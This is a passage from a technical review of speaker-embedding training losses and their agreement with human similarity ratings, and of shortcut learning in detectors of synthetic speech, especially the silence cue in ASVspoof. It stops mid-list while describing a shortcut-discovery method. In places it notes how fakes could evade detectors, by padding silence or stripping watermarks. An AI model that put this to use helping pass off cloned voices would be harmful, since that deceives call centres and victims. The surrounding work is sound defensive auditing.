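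where x is the held-out embedding, p_k is the average of speaker k's other embeddings in the batch, and w is a scale that the network learns. The sum covers every speaker in the batch, including the recording's own. The original version, by Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, has minus the distance in place of the scaled cosine. Anyone implementing it should check the sign, because the formula printed by Chung and colleagues omits the minus and, taken literally, would push a recording away from its own speaker.

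Neither loss has a term for how alike two different speakers sound. But the margin loss compares each recording with all 5,994 training speakers at every step, while the prototypical loss compares it only with speakers in the batch. The margin loss also requires a gap of fixed size, which the prototypical loss does not. With 400 speakers per batch, the most that Chen and colleagues used, a particular soundalike is in the batch about one time in 15. This may be why prototypical training leaves similar voices closer together, though nobody has tested that explanation.

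### Measuring agreement with listeners

Chen and colleagues compared seven losses: AM-Softmax and AAM-Softmax with a margin of 0.2, the same kind of classification loss without a margin, the original and angular prototypical losses, GE2E, and a supervised contrastive loss. They used each loss to train ECAPA-TDNN, Fast ResNet-34, ReDimNet, and two versions of a WavLM-based network, one with the pretrained part frozen and one with it trained further. They trained each combination on VoxCeleb2 three times, with different random seeds, for a total of 105 networks. The EERs are from VoxCeleb1-O.

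The listeners' ratings come from *VoxSim* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2024), in which twelve people rated pairs of VoxCeleb1 recordings from 1 ("definitely different speakers") to 6 ("definitely the same speaker"). They were told to focus only on the voice and ignore the words, the language and the acoustic surroundings.

Agreement is the Spearman rank correlation between the network's cosine scores and the listeners' average ratings. It is 1 if the network and the listeners put the pairs in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. Suppose listeners rate four pairs 1.0, 2.0, 3.5 and 4.5, and the network scores them 0.10, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.30. The network swaps the first two pairs but otherwise keeps the listeners' order, so the correlation is 0.8.

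Chen and colleagues used only the 16,905 pairs with different speakers. If same-speaker pairs were included, a network could do well just by recognising identity. Over all the rated pairs, scoring every same-speaker pair 1 and every other pair 0 gives a correlation of 0.715 with the ratings, even though these scores contain no information about degrees of likeness.

### Equal error rates, unequal agreement

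These are the averages for ECAPA-TDNN. The last column is a measure of how the network spreads out its speakers, explained below.

| Loss | EER | Agreement | Effective dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angular prototypical | 1.47% | 0.406 | 33.0 |
| Prototypical | 1.92% | 0.395 | 27.1 |
| Supervised contrastive | 5.59% | 0.295 | 34.3 |
| GE2E | 1.59% | 0.282 | 41.1 |
| Classification, no margin | 2.10% | 0.207 | 59.1 |
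| AAM-Softmax | 1.47% | 0.111 | 74.5 |
| AM-Softmax | 1.62% | 0.080 | 98.3 |

Replacing AAM-Softmax with the angular prototypical loss raised agreement from 0.111 to 0.406 and left the EER at 1.47%. Across all 35 combinations of loss and network, the rank correlation between EER and agreement was +0.07. Within single networks it ranged from −0.68 to +0.61, but with only seven losses per network, none of these correlations was distinguishable from zero. On every network, a prototypical loss had the highest agreement, at least three times that of AM-Softmax, which had the lowest.

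The type of loss does not explain all of the differences in agreement with human listeners. GE2E has almost the same formula as the angular prototypical loss, but its agreement was much lower on all five networks.

The result also applies only to fairly good verifiers, since nearly all the EERs were between 1% and 4%. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) tested a wider range of eleven public models, with EERs from 1.5% to 37.5%, against same-or-different judgments from 1,290 listeners. Better verifiers generally agreed more with the listeners (rank correlation 0.84), but that figure includes same-speaker pairs. For the 400 real pairs of different speakers, the published results give a correlation of only about 0.5. EER may help rule out very poor models but is little use for choosing among good ones.

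### Effective dimensionality

An embedding of 192 numbers can spread speakers evenly over many directions or mostly along a few. To measure the spread, Chen and colleagues averaged each speaker's embeddings and calculated how much the 1,251 averages varied along each of a set of perpendicular directions. These variances are the eigenvalues λ of the covariance matrix. The effective dimensionality is

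d_eff = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

For eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is 6² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 36 / 18 = 2. The speakers vary in three directions, but so unevenly that the result is the same as for two directions with equal variation. Eigenvalues of 2, 2 and 2 give 3, and eigenvalues of 6, 0 and 0 give 1. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the measure as a softer version of matrix rank, which counts every direction with any variation.

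Networks with a lower effective dimensionality agreed more with listeners. The rank correlation was −0.95 across the 35 combinations of network and loss, and between −0.71 and −1.00 within each network. The combinations share the same seven losses and the same ratings, so they amount to far fewer than 35 independent tests. A loss may also change other properties of the embedding that affect agreement.

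### Narrowing the embedding

To test whether embedding length itself matters, Chen and colleagues retrained ECAPA-TDNN with embeddings of different lengths, using four of the losses. The table shows two of those losses.

| Numbers in the embedding | AM-Softmax: EER | Agreement | d_eff | Angular prototypical: EER | Agreement | d_eff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.56% | 0.079 | 101.6 | 1.49% | 0.398 | 33.6 |
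| 192 | 1.62% | 0.080 | 98.3 | 1.47% | 0.406 | 33.0 |
| 32 | 2.74% | 0.252 | 23.9 | 2.15% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| 10 | 6.63% | 0.501 | 5.4 | 5.49% | 0.529 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 20.48% | 0.738 | 1.5 | 13.60% | 0.666 | 2.1 |

With an embedding of only three numbers, AM-Softmax went from the lowest agreement with human listeners in the study to the highest, 0.74. But EER was much higher at this size, between 13% and 37% depending on the loss. AAM-Softmax had the 37% EER, and its training failed in two of the three runs. Its agreement averaged 0.287, compared with 0.685 for an embedding of ten numbers.

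This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because the researchers changed the length of the embedding and kept the loss the same. But effective dimensionality does not determine agreement by itself. In the table, the 32-number embedding trained with AM-Softmax has a lower effective dimensionality than the 192-number embedding trained with the angular prototypical loss (23.9 compared with 33.0), yet its agreement is also lower (0.252 compared with 0.406).

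Chen and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that low-dimensional embeddings match how people hear voices, which earlier perceptual studies had described with only a few dimensions. The speakers' sex could be a simpler explanation. An embedding with an effective dimensionality of 1.5 varies mostly along one direction. If that direction separates men from women, the similarity scores would match many of the ratings, since listeners seldom think a man and a woman sound alike. Ahn and colleagues paired recordings at random and don't mention matching them by sex. If half the pairs were mixed-sex and listeners rated all of them as less similar than any same-sex pair, scoring same-sex pairs 1 and mixed-sex pairs 0 would give a correlation of about 0.87 with the ratings.

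Chen and colleagues left out same-speaker pairs, which removed the same kind of easy distinction, but they report no separate result for same-sex pairs. Calculating one would require only the existing recordings and ratings, along with the sex of each speaker.

### Disagreement is not proof of a shortcut

A network that ranks voices differently from people is a poor way to judge clones under the listener standard, but under the stability standard for verification, it may be using a reliable cue that people miss. Listeners in the VoxSim test had an EER of 17.7%, while Ahn and colleagues' two verification networks had EERs below 1% on VoxCeleb1. The trials were different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the networks use information about speakers that listeners do not.

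The bottleneck experiment supports this. Limiting AM-Softmax's embedding to three dimensions raised its EER from 1.6% to 20.5%, so the missing dimensions had helped to identify people. Lost channel information may have contributed, but it is unlikely to be the main reason, because roughly nine in ten VoxCeleb trials compare different videos, where channel cues give little help in recognising the same person. An auditor could check by running the wide and narrow networks on crossed trials. If the extra dimensions mostly carry the voice, narrowing should also raise the error on different speakers from one recording, whereas it should do less harm there, or even help, if they mostly carry the channel.

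Chen and colleagues note that the narrow network's EER of 20.5% is within the range reported for people. The network may still misjudge different pairs than listeners do.

A network can agree closely with human listeners and still rely on shortcuts. Of the public models, Resemblyzer, which was trained with GE2E, agreed best with Tang and Groh's listeners. Carbonneau and colleagues used the same software, and a simple treble cut disrupted its scores more than any other network's. Listeners may also respond to more than the voice. In Tang and Groh's test, they answered "same" for 91% of comparisons between two parts of one recording, but for only 69% between two recordings of one person. Differences in mood, speaking style, room or microphone could explain the gap. If listeners do react to the recording channel, a network that is also affected by it will agree with them more.

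### How far the ratings can be trusted

Each pair in Chen and colleagues' analysis has only about two ratings, so the average depends heavily on who rated it. This noise lowers the highest correlation a network can reach. Tang and Groh collected about 39 judgments for each real pair of different speakers and estimated a reliability of 0.85, meaning that averages from a second group of listeners of the same size would have a correlation of 0.85 with the first group's averages. From that estimate, the standard formula for adding or removing raters gives a reliability of about 0.22 for two judgments. The highest correlation expected for a perfect model is the square root of that reliability, about 0.47.

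The narrow network's 0.738 is far above this, so the VoxSim ratings must be easier to predict. One reason is that a six-point rating holds more information than a yes-or-no answer. Another is that Ahn and colleagues discarded pairs whose highest and lowest ratings differed by more than three points. A third may be VoxSim's mixture of sexes, since Tang and Groh compared only speakers of the same sex, age bracket and broad accent group.

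Sparse ratings cannot easily explain the differences between losses, because every network was tested on the same pairs and repeated training runs gave similar results. The larger worry is that the ratings all come from one listening test with a dozen people. Ahn and colleagues also asked these listeners to use the six scores about equally often, which may have made them draw distinctions they otherwise wouldn't have.

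Two other studies provide partial checks. On Tang and Groh's real pairs of different speakers, Resemblyzer's scores correlated at 0.520 with the share of listeners who answered "same". Four models trained with AAM-Softmax had lower correlations, between 0.365 and 0.409, although their EERs were below 2% and Resemblyzer's was 12%. A model that is worse at verification can therefore match listeners' judgments of similarity better, even when the speakers' sex gives no help. The x-vector model, a classifier trained without a margin, reached 0.472, and removing the margin also raised agreement for all five of Chen and colleagues' networks. But the public models differ in architecture and training data as well as in loss.

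*Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?* (Kishi, Yagi and colleagues, 2026) compared similarity scores from 43 pretrained speech and audio models with listeners' ratings of same-sex speaker pairs from a Japanese and an English collection. Agreement was partial and varied greatly between models. It fell in the deeper layers of models fine-tuned to transcribe speech, but stayed fairly steady across the layers of a WavLM model trained to represent speakers. This supports the broad claim that the training objective matters, but the study did not compare margin losses with prototypical ones.

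### Choosing a judge for clones

The three-number embedding is a poor choice for scoring clones despite its high agreement with listeners. At its EER threshold, it accepts about one stranger in five as the target, so a clone could pass by resembling a broad type of voice. The full-length network with the angular prototypical loss is a safer choice because its better agreement comes without a higher EER.

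Developers can also train a model directly on listeners' ratings. When Ahn and colleagues fine-tuned a WavLM-based verifier to predict their listeners' ratings, the correlation between its scores and ratings of new speakers rose from 0.752 to 0.835. These figures include same-speaker pairs, so they are not comparable with Chen and colleagues' figures. On a separate collection that included converted voices, the same training raised the correlation from 0.439 to 0.566.

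Such a check on synthetic speech matters because Chen and colleagues used only genuine recordings of different people, whereas an evaluator has to compare a clone with its target. When Tang and Groh asked listeners to make that comparison, they judged the clone and the real speaker to be different people in 41% of responses. Resemblyzer's scores on these pairs correlated with the listeners' judgments at 0.513, barely above the 0.498 of the best AAM-Softmax model, so most of the advantage it had shown with real speakers disappeared.

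Tang and Groh also fitted a line to predict the listeners' answers from the cosine scores of real recordings. For all eleven models, high-scoring pairs with synthetic speech convinced fewer listeners than the line predicted. A developer who sets a pass mark using only real recordings will therefore tend to overestimate how many people a high-scoring clone would convince.

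## Silence as a cue in detectors of synthetic speech

A good voice clone can pass speaker verification because it sounds like the customer, so call centres and forensic examiners also need a detector of synthetic speech. The detector scores a single recording, and the score should be high for real speech and low for spoofed speech, which a machine has generated or converted from another voice. A miss is a real recording that the detector rejects, and a false acceptance is a spoofed one that it accepts as real. A detector should rely on traces that synthesis leaves in the sound, but in the most widely used dataset, the silence at the beginning and end of a clip is also a strong clue to whether the clip is real.

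### The ASVspoof datasets

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges, each with its own dataset. The silence research mostly concerns the "logical access" part of the 2019 edition, which contains synthetic and converted speech fed directly into the system, without a loudspeaker. According to Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, the real speech in this part comes from VCTK, a collection of around 100 speakers recorded in an anechoic chamber. The 2021 edition used speech from the same synthesis systems, sent through telephone and internet connections.

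The training part of the 2019 dataset has 2,580 real and 22,800 spoofed clips, the development part has about as many, and the evaluation part has 7,355 real and 63,882 spoofed clips (Elabid and Arar, 2026, *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*). The training and development parts use the same six attacks (the systems that produce the fakes). The evaluation part uses thirteen other attacks, only two of which reuse algorithms from training. A detector that does well on the evaluation part seems to have learned something general about synthetic speech.

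### Longer silences in the real recordings

Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues noticed in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021) that the real clips had much longer silences at their ends than clips from many of the attacks. Speech synthesisers are usually designed to produce no silence before or after a sentence, and developers often trim such silence from the training data.

A small neural network trained only on the length of each clip's opening silence had an EER of 31.09% on the development part and 15.12% on the evaluation part. It did better on the evaluation part because more of the new attacks there have telltale silences. Its EER was 19.93% and 17.42% on two parts of the 2021 dataset.

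This shows that the cue was available, but not that ordinary detectors used it. Müller and colleagues therefore trained three larger networks on spectrograms of the clips, with and without the silence at the ends:

| Network | Known attacks, full clips | Known attacks, trimmed | Mostly new attacks, full clips | Mostly new attacks, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 7.08% | 8.83% | 5.87% | 27.23% |
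| Convolutional | 0.15% | 0.68% | 7.48% | 26.27% |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 0.84% | 6.21% | 8.33% | 27.28% |

With silence trimmed from the recordings, the convolutional network was still almost perfect at recognising the attacks it had trained on, so it had found other cues for them. Those cues did not carry over to the new attacks, whereas silence did, because the old and new synthesisers both produced audio in which speech began immediately. Testing on new attacks therefore failed to expose the shortcut and even gave higher scores to models that used it.

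In another experiment, the researchers trimmed only the test clips, and the EER of a recurrent network trained on full clips rose from 7.35% to 35.32%. As with shuffled speech, part of this rise comes from unfamiliar input. A recurrent network trained on trimmed clips had an EER of 27.28%, so about 20 of the 28 points reflect missing information, and the other 8 or so reflect the mismatch between training and test clips.

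The error rate of RawNet2, an official 2021 baseline that takes the raw sound wave as input, rose from 3.61% to 15.50% when the researchers trimmed the silence. Elabid and Arar point out that the study does not specify whether the test clips were also trimmed, so the increase may partly reflect a mismatch between training and test clips.

Müller and colleagues argue that the content of a silence can be a legitimate cue, since a real pause contains faint background noise and traces of the microphone that a synthesiser may fail to imitate. Its duration is a shortcut, because anyone can add half a second of silence to a fake. Trimming removes both, so these experiments do not show how much of the drop in performance comes from losing each. Cutting the silences in all clips to the same short length could separate the two effects, since it would keep the content but make the duration useless.

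### Planting a shortcut on purpose

The silence cue was an accident of the dataset, but Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023), in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, added cues deliberately to find out which ones a detector would use. They altered every clip of one class in the training data, for example by adding white noise to all the real recordings. They then altered either the same class or the opposite class in the test data. If the detector has learned that noise means "real", it should do very well when the same class is altered and very badly when the opposite class is.

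Besides noise, they tried MP3 compression, random changes in loudness, replacing a share of the non-speech frames with zeros, and μ-law encoding, a coarse way of storing sound. The study prints identical error rates for its two neural networks in every condition, although its analysis of their scores gives different results, so one of the columns is almost certainly a mistake. Newer figures come from Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, an extension by the same four researchers. They compare a Gaussian mixture model, an older statistical method, with AASIST, a neural network trained here with random distortions of the sound wave. The table gives the EERs after training with altered real clips:

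| Alteration | Statistical: real clips altered in test | Statistical: spoofed clips altered in test | AASIST: real clips altered in test | AASIST: spoofed clips altered in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 0.00% | 99.99% | 0.88% | 35.96% |
| White noise | 0.00% | 99.98% | 0.22% | 99.82% |
| Loudness | 7.61% | 8.44% | 2.20% | 7.79% |
| Non-speech zeroed | 2.40% | 81.67% | 1.33% | 1.90% |
| μ-law | 0.41% | 78.79% | 1.98% | 2.26% |

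An EER near 100% means that the detector separates the classes almost perfectly, but it does so using the planted cue, which now indicates the wrong class. Without any alteration, the statistical detector had an EER of 7.92%.

AASIST was robust to some of the planted cues, but noise made it fail completely. When Sahidullah and colleagues zeroed the silence in real training clips and spoofed test clips, AASIST's EER was only 1.90%, but it was 27.06% when they zeroed the silence in spoofed training clips and real test clips. They conclude that altering spoofed training clips generally does more harm than altering real ones, but their AASIST results show no comparable difference for the other four alterations.

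These experiments show that a detector can exploit a cue that always matches the label, but not that any public dataset contains such a cue. Sahidullah and colleagues also varied the proportion of altered test clips, and error rates changed gradually between the extremes.

A planted cue of this kind could easily arise in practice, because some companies add an inaudible watermark to the speech they generate. In *The Watermark Shortcut*, from June 2026, detectors trained on watermarked fakes and unmarked human speech learned to treat the watermark as a sign of fake speech. They then rejected real speech that had a watermark, and an attacker could evade them by removing the watermark from fake speech. Training with watermarks on both classes fixed the problem.

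#### Modelling the scores

An error rate combines the scores of both classes, so the researchers also fitted a linear model to the scores themselves. For the planted cues, it reduces to three gaps between the average scores of real and spoofed clips:

- d + 2β if the cue marks the same class in training and test
- d if there is no planted cue
- d − 2β if the cue marks the opposite class

Here d is the effect of the speech being genuine, and β is the effect of the cue. For the statistical detector with added noise, d was 0.120 and β was 0.533, in standard deviations of the scores. This gives gaps of 1.19, 0.12 and −0.95, where the negative value means that fakes score higher than real speech. But a detector with an EER of 7.92% on the unaltered clips should have a gap of about two standard deviations on them, if its scores are roughly normally distributed, so the linear model predicts the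 direction of the effect correctly but not its size.

For datasets that nobody has altered, Sahidullah and colleagues propose a nuisance score. They measure a suspect property w, such as the proportion of non-speech in a clip, and compute

nuisance score = log [ p(w | real) / p(w | spoofed) ]

from the training data. A positive value means that the clip's proportion of silence is more typical of real recordings. They then test whether this score helps to predict the detector's output.

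For AASIST, the coefficient for silence was 3.89 among real clips and −1.49 among spoofed ones, both much larger in magnitude than the coefficients for background noise. The researchers take this as evidence that the amount of silence influences the detector. The negative coefficient for spoofed clips is hard to reconcile with a simple silence shortcut, which would give higher scores to fakes with realistic silences. The statistical model gives each attack its own average score, so it may miss a shortcut that works mainly by separating one attack from another.

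They also applied the method to speaker verification on VoxCeleb. The cosine score for a pair of clips rose by 0.534 if the speaker was the same and by a further 0.171 if the recording was too, while a shared sex or country each added only about 0.01. With impostors of the same sex and country, the EER was 0.39% when same-speaker pairs came from the same recording and 2.63% when they came from different recordings. This fits the earlier advice to keep same-recording pairs out of a trial list.

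### A causal account

If an intervention raises a detector's error rate, the detector may have relied on a shortcut, or the altered sound may be harder to judge. To distinguish these explanations, *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) starts from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects.

The first cause is the mechanism M that produced the speech, either a human vocal tract or a synthesis system. It determines the true label S, real or spoofed. It also leaves two kinds of trace in the recording x:

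- **Z, lasting synthesis traces,** come with the method of synthesis itself, such as the phase errors of a vocoder, the component that produces the sound wave. A detector should rely on these.
- **C_d, dataset-specific artefacts,** come from choices that another developer could have made differently, such as trimming the silence or setting every clip to the same peak level.

A third influence, C_i, is channel effects such as telephone codecs, which also alter the recording but do not depend on whether the speech is real. The detector converts the recording into an embedding Ẑ, from which it makes a decision.

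Ideally, once one knows Z, the embedding should reveal nothing further about C_d or C_i. In symbols, with ⟂ for "is independent of" and | for "given",

Ẑ ⟂ (C_d, C_i) | Z

A detector has a shortcut on C_d if two conditions hold together:

1. C_d is associated with the label in the training data.
2. The embedding depends on C_d even when Z is given.

In the 2019 dataset, the first condition holds for silence because all the real clips come from one collection and the fakes come from a few synthesisers that trim silence. Domain shift, by contrast, comes from a change in something like C_i.

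The second condition concerns what the embedding encodes, but the interventions that Rubio and colleagues propose measure changes in the decision, so they test what the detector uses. They reason that altering a finished recording cannot change how it was synthesised, so if altering C_d without hiding Z makes the detector worse, the detector must have relied on C_d.

Adding silence suits this test because it leaves the speech intact, whereas filtering out a band of frequencies may remove the synthesis traces. The argument assumes that silence itself contains no such traces, which the point about the content of silence gives some reason to doubt. It also assumes that the added silence is ordinary enough not to cause detector errors merely by being unusual.

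### Screening eleven descriptors

The first condition concerns only the data, so an auditor can check it without a detector. Rubio and colleagues measured eleven properties of each clip, including silence lengths, speech power and signal quality. For each, they compared real and spoofed clips by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two distributions and A is their average,

JSD = ½ KL(P ‖ A) + ½ KL(Q ‖ A)

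where KL(P ‖ A) is the average of log₂(P/A), weighted by P. The divergence is 0 bits if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they never overlap. Suppose 80% of real clips but only 20% of fakes open with more than 0.3 seconds of silence. The average distribution is half and half, so each KL term is 0.8 × log₂(1.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.4) = 0.28, and so is the divergence. This is the number of bits that the long-or-short distinction gives about the label when both classes are equally common.

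The researchers plotted each property's divergence in the training data against its divergence in the evaluation data. A property that separates the classes in training but not in evaluation is a fragile shortcut. Measures of silence separated the classes strongly in both parts of the 2019 dataset, less in the 2021 evaluation data, and hardly at all in the ASVspoof 5 evaluation data. The divergence for measures of signal quality stayed near zero throughout. The length of the opening silence varied greatly between attacks and was almost enough by itself to identify several of them.

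Adding the ASVspoof 5 training clips to those from 2019 made the silence measures more predictive of the label in the training data, because silence is also related to the label in the new clips.

Screening takes little effort, but it examines one property at a time. Two properties that each look harmless could predict the label in combination, and the plot shows only properties that someone measured.

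### Padding the clips

For the second condition, Rubio and colleagues tested detectors that combine XLS-R, a large pretrained speech model, with a classifier. They altered the evaluation clips in thirteen ways:

- adding 4.0 seconds of digital silence or white noise before or after the clip (four interventions)
- removing one of three frequency bands, or lowering the sampling rate to 8,000 measurements a second
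- mixing in noise at three levels, or changing the peak level to one of two values

They applied each either to the spoofed clips alone or to both classes, and kept each detector's threshold fixed. Their measure is the relative rise in detection cost:

δ = (cost on altered clips − cost on clean clips) / cost on clean clips

RB-19 was trained on the 2019 data with RawBoost, a method that adds random distortions to the sound wave. With noise before the spoofed clips, its δ was 65.95, so its cost rose from 0.004 to 0.004 × 66.95 = 0.27. DA-19 was trained on the same data with a broader set of alterations, including trimming the silence. Its δ was only 0.42, but its clean cost was 0.203, so its cost with the noise was 0.203 × 1.42 = 0.29. RB-19's δ was therefore 157 times DA-19's, although DA-19 had the slightly higher cost with the noise.

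The absolute rise in cost is more useful here, because it translates into errors. With the usual ASVspoof weights, which Wang and colleagues also give for ASVspoof 5,

cost = 1.90 × miss rate + false-acceptance rate

If only the spoofed clips change and the threshold stays the same, the miss rate cannot change, so the whole rise in cost comes from a larger share of fakes passing as real. The table applies this to the five detectors. In their names, "19" means the detector was trained on the 2019 data alone, and "24" means ASVspoof 5 was added.

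| Detector | Clean cost | δ, noise before | Cost, noise before | Extra fakes accepted, noise before | Extra fakes accepted, noise after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RB-19 | 0.004 | +65.95 | 0.27 | 26 points | 18 points |
| RB-24 | 0.006 | +18.83 | 0.12 | 11 points | 2 points |
| RB-19, XLS-R frozen | 0.109 | +0.81 | 0.20 | 9 points | 4 points |
| DA-19 | 0.203 | +0.42 | 0.29 | 9 points | 7 points |
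| DA-24 | 0.261 | −0.27 | 0.19 | −7 points | −6 points |

The clean cost of 0.004 is rounded, so RB-19's final cost could be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.30. Across that range, padding made RB-19 accept about a quarter of the fakes, roughly three times the increase for DA-19. The relative increase in cost shows that RB-19's near-perfect result on clean clips was fragile. Judging by final cost, though, DA-19 was no safer on padded fakes, partly because it was much worse to begin with.

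The results of Rubio and colleagues do not support their conclusion that the DA detectors no longer depend on silence at all. DA-19 still accepted 9 points more of the padded fakes. When both classes were padded, its cost fell to 0.18, which means that it also rejected about 6 points fewer of the real clips. Padding therefore still made the detector more likely to accept both real and fake speech, as the shortcut would predict, and the two effects on the cost nearly cancelled out. DA-24 was also still sensitive to padding, but in the opposite direction. With noise before every clip, its cost rose to 0.91, which means that it rejected 38 points more of the real clips.

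The same problem affects a comparison between datasets. RB-19's δ for noise before the fakes fell from 65.95 on the 2019 data to 0.67 on the 2021 data, which the researchers attribute to the weaker link between silence and label there. But most of the apparent drop comes from the larger denominator, since the clean cost on the 2021 data was 0.302. At that clean cost, a δ of 0.67 still means 20 points more fakes accepted.

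#### Does any speech remain in the input?

The inference requires the detector to receive the speech along with the padding. The detectors take 64,600 samples, or 4.04 seconds at 16,000 samples a second, and 4.0 seconds of padding is 64,000 samples. If the software adds the padding before cutting the clip to its first 64,600 samples, only 600 samples of the original remain, which is 37.5 milliseconds, less than a syllable. Rubio and colleagues do not say whether the padding or the cutting comes first.

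Their results for padding both classes partly test this calculation. If the input hid the class completely, the cost would be at least 1.0, the cost of accepting every clip. RB-19's cost was about 0.27, so it could still tell most fakes from real speech. Either more of the clip reached the detector than the calculation suggests, or the first 37.5 milliseconds revealed the class. The second explanation could be true because real recordings typically open with faint room noise.

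Padding *after* the clip is the safer test because keeping only the beginning then preserves the speech. With this padding, RB-19's acceptance rate for fakes still rose by 18 points, which supports the conclusion that it relied on silence. RB-24's increase fell from 11 points to 2, so its dependence on silence is much less certain.

Even this version changes more than the silence, because the RB detectors normally fill a short input by repeating the clip, so padding also removes the repeated speech. And 4.0 seconds is far longer than the silences in the training data. A cleaner intervention would add only a few tenths of a second of silence, the amount by which real and spoofed clips differ, after confirming that all the speech still fits in the input.

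#### Separating shortcuts from domain shift

Removing the frequencies below 2,000 hertz from both classes harmed every detector. Rubio and colleagues interpret the harm as a result of hiding the synthesis traces, not as evidence of a shortcut, which is reasonable because the band also contains much of the speech. In the 2021 data, the largest relative rises under telephone codecs were similar for RB-19 and DA-19, at 0.81 and 0.68, whereas padding had affected the two very differently. The researchers take such uniform harm to indicate domain shift. It helps support that conclusion but doesn't prove it, since a shortcut that all the detectors had learned would also harm them alike.

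Comparing RB with DA cannot isolate the effect of trimming, because the DA training also added echo, background noise, codecs and gaps in time, any of which might change how a detector responds to padding. On the unaltered 2021 data, DA-19 had a higher cost (0.442) than RB-19 (0.302).

### Whether layer rankings survive trimming

Many detectors build on a pretrained speech model, and researchers rank the model's layers to find which ones represent the traces of synthesis. The ranking is misleading if a layer ranks highly because it represents silence well. In November 2026, Elabid and Arar tested for this problem in the twelve layers of WavLM Base. They froze the model and trained a small classifier on each layer, once with full clips and once with the silence trimmed. They then tested every classifier on both kinds of clip, as in the grid for shuffled speech.

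The main trimming rule removed audio at either end of a recording that was more than 40 decibels quieter than the loudest moment. Trimming raised the error at every layer. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.58 between the layer rankings with and without trimming on the 2019 evaluation data, so about 52 of the 66 pairs of layers kept their order. Layer 5 stayed the best, but layers 1 and 2, whose errors rose most, fell to near the bottom.

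Stricter trimming, at 20 or 15 decibels, lowered τ to between 0.36 and 0.48, and at 15 decibels layer 6 became the best. These thresholds may also remove quiet speech, so removing silence is not the only possible cause of these changes. The ranking held up fairly well as a guide for choosing a layer to build on, but not as support for claims about what the early layers represent.

When Elabid and Arar trimmed only the test clips, the EER of classifiers trained on full clips rose by 6.3 to 19.9 points, depending on the layer. But on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake speech by public figures, training on trimmed clips lowered the error of the classifiers for layers 6, 8 and 9 even when the test clips kept their silence. For layers 3 to 5, trimming the test clips helped only the classifiers trained on trimmed clips. Removing silence can therefore improve a detector on outside data even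 if its measured error rises on the dataset it was trained on.

WavLM's first layer rescales its output using averages over the whole input, so padding a clip with zeros also changes the embedding of the speech. In the study's sample of 500 clips, padding to a fixed length changed the layer-4 representation by 31% on average. A detector built on WavLM could therefore get worse after padding even if it never used silence as a cue. Before running a padding test on another model, an auditor should check how that model rescales its input.

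### A component that detects only silence

*Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (Negroni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector whose reliance on silence is easy to see. The detector consists of five small "experts", each trained to recognise one known fault of synthetic speech, such as degraded phase or an overly smooth spectrum. Each expert learns from real recordings and copies to which the researchers added that fault. It outputs a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if the evidence favours "fake", and the detector adds the five ratios together.

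To show how this can reveal a shortcut, they added a sixth expert that receives only the durations of silences. For its training, they shortened long pauses in real speech and made the pauses more similar in length. The detector's EER on the 2019 evaluation data fell from 19.76% to about 12%.

The gain was greatest for an attack that combines the synthesiser Tacotron 2 with the vocoder WaveRNN. On average, the five original experts' scores for its clips added up to −0.48, which slightly favours "real". The silence expert's score of 2.27 raised the total to 1.79, which favours "fake". Elabid and Arar found that trimming also had its largest effect for this attack, between 16.7 and 24.3 points.

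The lower EER is a warning about the dataset, because silence duration was already known to be a flaw in it. With an unfamiliar cue, a similar gain would not show whether the cue was a shortcut or a genuine trace of synthesis. The lower EER also does not show that any other detector uses silence. In the causal account, the silence expert is evidence for the first condition but has no bearing on the second.

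### What ASVspoof 5 changed

The ASVspoof organisers had already checked for this problem in 2021. Elabid and Arar recount that the challenge that year included hidden test clips containing only speech, on which the leading detectors did worse. For ASVspoof 5, the organisers removed the silence at both ends of every evaluation clip, so a detector can no longer score well on those clips by measuring that silence.

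The organisers also replaced the studio recordings with volunteers' audiobook readings, taken from a collection that covers more than 4,000 speakers and many recording devices. The evaluation data for the detection task contain 138,688 real clips and 542,086 spoofed clips from 16 attacks, with the same range of codecs applied to both classes. The people who made the spoofed clips tuned some of them against detectors as well as speaker-verification systems.

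The training clips keep their silences, however, which is why adding those clips strengthened the silence cue in the screening by Rubio and colleagues. A detector trained on them can still learn the shortcut and will then do badly on the evaluation clips, so developers themselves have to trim or balance the silences. Trimming the ends of a clip also leaves the pauses within sentences. If those pauses are shorter or more regular in synthetic speech than in human speech, a detector could still use the difference. An auditor would need to alter the pauses to find out whether it does.

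## Finding unlisted shortcuts in sound and health classifiers

The tests described so far require an auditor to already suspect a particular shortcut. A probe needs labels for the property being tested, and an auditor would pad clips with silence only after suspecting that silence matters. To find shortcuts they don't already suspect, auditors can examine which moments of a clip influence the classifier, the records about the people in the dataset, and the parts of a recording that should contain no evidence about the correct label.

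### Turning influential moments into words

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, describe a search that produces a short list of words for each class:

1. Divide a clip into pieces of 100 milliseconds. Make many copies with different pieces masked by silence or noise, and run the classifier on each copy.
2. Train a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the classifier's response from the list of masked pieces. The pieces that matter most to the forest's predictions are the influential ones.
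3. Keep the most influential 10% of the clip and silence the rest. A ten-second clip keeps about one second of sound.
4. Have six audio-language models, which take sound as input and answer in text, describe what remains.
5. For each of these models, have a text model merge the captions of 30 clips per class into five concepts. A concept has to recur across clips and be absent from the other classes.
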